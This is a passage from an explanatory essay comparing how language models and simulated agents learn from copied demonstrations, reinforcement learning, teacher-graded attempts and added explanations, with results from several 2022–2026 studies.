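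Varied instructions did not help enough with harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with two boxes, where the models also needed demonstrations that included written reasoning as well as the answer. With both changes, copying matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. But Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from a model that had first practiced the same tasks by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions, so the copying models benefited from that practice without doing any themselves.

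Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to copy solutions worked less well at first, but that version had seen one solution to each problem, while the version trained by reinforcement learning had made eight attempts. The researchers therefore gave the copying models more solutions to learn from.

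| Solutions the copy learned from | Number | Reasoning outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many solutions of any kind, including about 98,000 wrong ones | About 138,000 | About the same |
| The same number, with 90 percent from the practiced model and 10 percent from a larger one | About 138,000 | Better |

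Solutions with wrong answers can help because they can still contain many correct steps. Hou and colleagues also found that larger collections included more of the rarer methods for solving a problem, and that models trained on these collections used those methods more often on new kinds of questions.

They proved a related result for a very simple network, in which each question has $K$ possible methods of solution. Suppose only one method can solve a new question. For large $K$, copying works almost perfectly if at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations used that method. If no more than $1/K$ of them did, the copy gives the right answer at most half the time. With 100 methods, these thresholds would be about 22 percent and 1 percent. Real demonstrators tend to have favorite methods, so many useful ones may appear in fewer than 1 percent of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in this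 network learns all the methods equally well, because each earns the same reward.

The best result slightly overstates how well copying works, because Hou and colleagues tried three mixtures of solutions and singled out the one with the best test scores. Some of the tests may also have measured the form of the answers more than the reasoning. On one multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a copy trained on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1 percent. Guessing would score about 10 percent, so this copy must often have failed to give an answer in a form that could be graded.

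"Memorization" is therefore a poor name for what goes wrong. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also differed in how long they trained the models and whether the examples included long written reasoning. Models can apply what they learn by copying to new rules and subjects if the examples are varied, numerous and well explained. In the two most successful cases, most or all of those examples came from a model that had practiced.

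### Copied style, copied reasoning and graded attempts

A model trained to imitate another can sound much more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitating models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more exacting tests showed hardly any improvement on tasks that the training answers did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. Watching a demonstration has a similar effect on people, whose form improves more than their results.

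Most of the answers in that study gave conclusions with little reasoning. Engineers have since trained models on long written solutions, but disagree about what this teaches. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one experiment in which as few as 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. A model can't learn mathematics from 10 faulty solutions, so the examples probably prompted it to use abilities it already had. Other studies in the survey find that training on written reasoning extends what a model can do. Both could be true, depending on how much the model had learned beforehand. Training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning appears to help weak models and can hold back strong ones.

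A good written solution has the same gap as a good cyclist's log, because it rarely shows how to recover from the student's own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this. The student model writes its own solution, and a stronger teacher model then grades every word of it. In a common version, the penalty for a word $y$ is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that model would have given the word at that point. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is about 3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the penalty is slightly negative, which counts in the student's favor. The student learns which particular step went wrong, whereas a score for the final answer tells it only that something did.

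This method is interactive imitation, like DAgger, but the expert is a machine and doesn't tire. The Qwen3 technical report (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to imitate solutions from larger models. The test was 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Training | Average score | Computing time (hours on one graphics processor) |
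|---|---|---|
| Copied solutions only | 55.0 percent | |
| Copied solutions, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 percent | 17,920 |
| Copied solutions, then graded attempts | 74.4 percent | 1,800 |

Grading the student's attempts gave the better result with a tenth of the computing time. That figure excludes the computing time used to build the teacher, which had learned partly by reinforcement learning. The method also needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it can't by itself explain how the best model in the world improves. For a student with such a teacher, the result supports Ryle's view that examples alone are not enough.

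### Adding explanations

A learner can't tell from a correct move or a score alone which feature of a situation made the move correct. In *Tell Me Why!* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a sentence of explanation could provide this information. A simulated agent entered a room with four objects and received a reward for choosing the odd one out. After it chose, the simulator produced a short explanation, for example that the choice was wrong because another object had the same color. The agent had to learn to predict these explanations as well as to earn rewards. Agents trained this way did far better than agents that learned from rewards alone.

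In another version, one object in each training room differed from the rest in color, shape and texture all at once, so the agents could not learn from any number of rewards which feature mattered. Some agents received explanations that mentioned only shape, and others received ones that mentioned only color. In later rooms, one object stood out in color, another in shape and a third in texture. The agents mostly chose the object that stood out in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

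In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to experiment just by copying recordings of an expert. The expert changed several variables one at a time, saw which of them affected a target and then used what it had found. The recordings left out certain causal links. When the program later met a system with one of those links, it applied the expert's method, discovering the link through its own experiments and then using it.

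This counts against the prediction that a program can't learn from copying alone what to do when the usual reason for an action no longer applies. A program can learn this if the record shows the expert investigating and the program is also free to investigate. For example, it might learn this from a log of nurses checking the patient's heart before deciding whether to give fluid for low blood pressure, but not from a log that only shows them giving fluid. In a more complicated simulated world, the program needed explanations in its training data to succeed. The simulator generated these explanations automatically and they were always right, unlike those the surgeons gave in the teaching studies.

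Lampinen and others applied the idea to large language models in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025). They found that a model trained on made-up facts often missed simple consequences of them. For example, it might learn that one imaginary animal is larger than another but fail to say which is smaller. The same model could usually draw the conclusion when the facts were in its prompt. Its answers improved when the researchers had it write out such conclusions and added them to the training data. Students who explain worked examples to themselves benefit in much the same way.

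Physical Intelligence said in April 2026 that its π0.7 model could work out how to use an appliance when coached in words, according to ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills*. The statement includes no comparison with an uncoached robot, so it shows that such coaching is possible but not how much it helps.

### Proofs that nobody could demonstrate

By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical results that no mathematician had known how to prove, including some famous open problems. There were no human demonstrations of these proofs for the models to copy.

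Copying may still have played a part. A new proof is mostly made of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and a model can learn the steps from existing proofs. In principle, a model trained only to copy could write thousands of attempts, and a proof checker could pick out one that works. But a record of past proofs can't show which attempts at a new proof are good, so the model needs a check on its own results, either during training, as in reinforcement learning, or while it is working on the problem. AlphaGo Zero used both, since it searched for better moves during play and then trained its network to imitate what the search had found.

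Mathematics suits this kind of training because checking a formal proof by computer takes far less time than finding one. A nurse who decides not to call the surgeon may not find out until the next morning whether she was right, and no one would let a program learn to make this decision by getting it wrong a thousand times.
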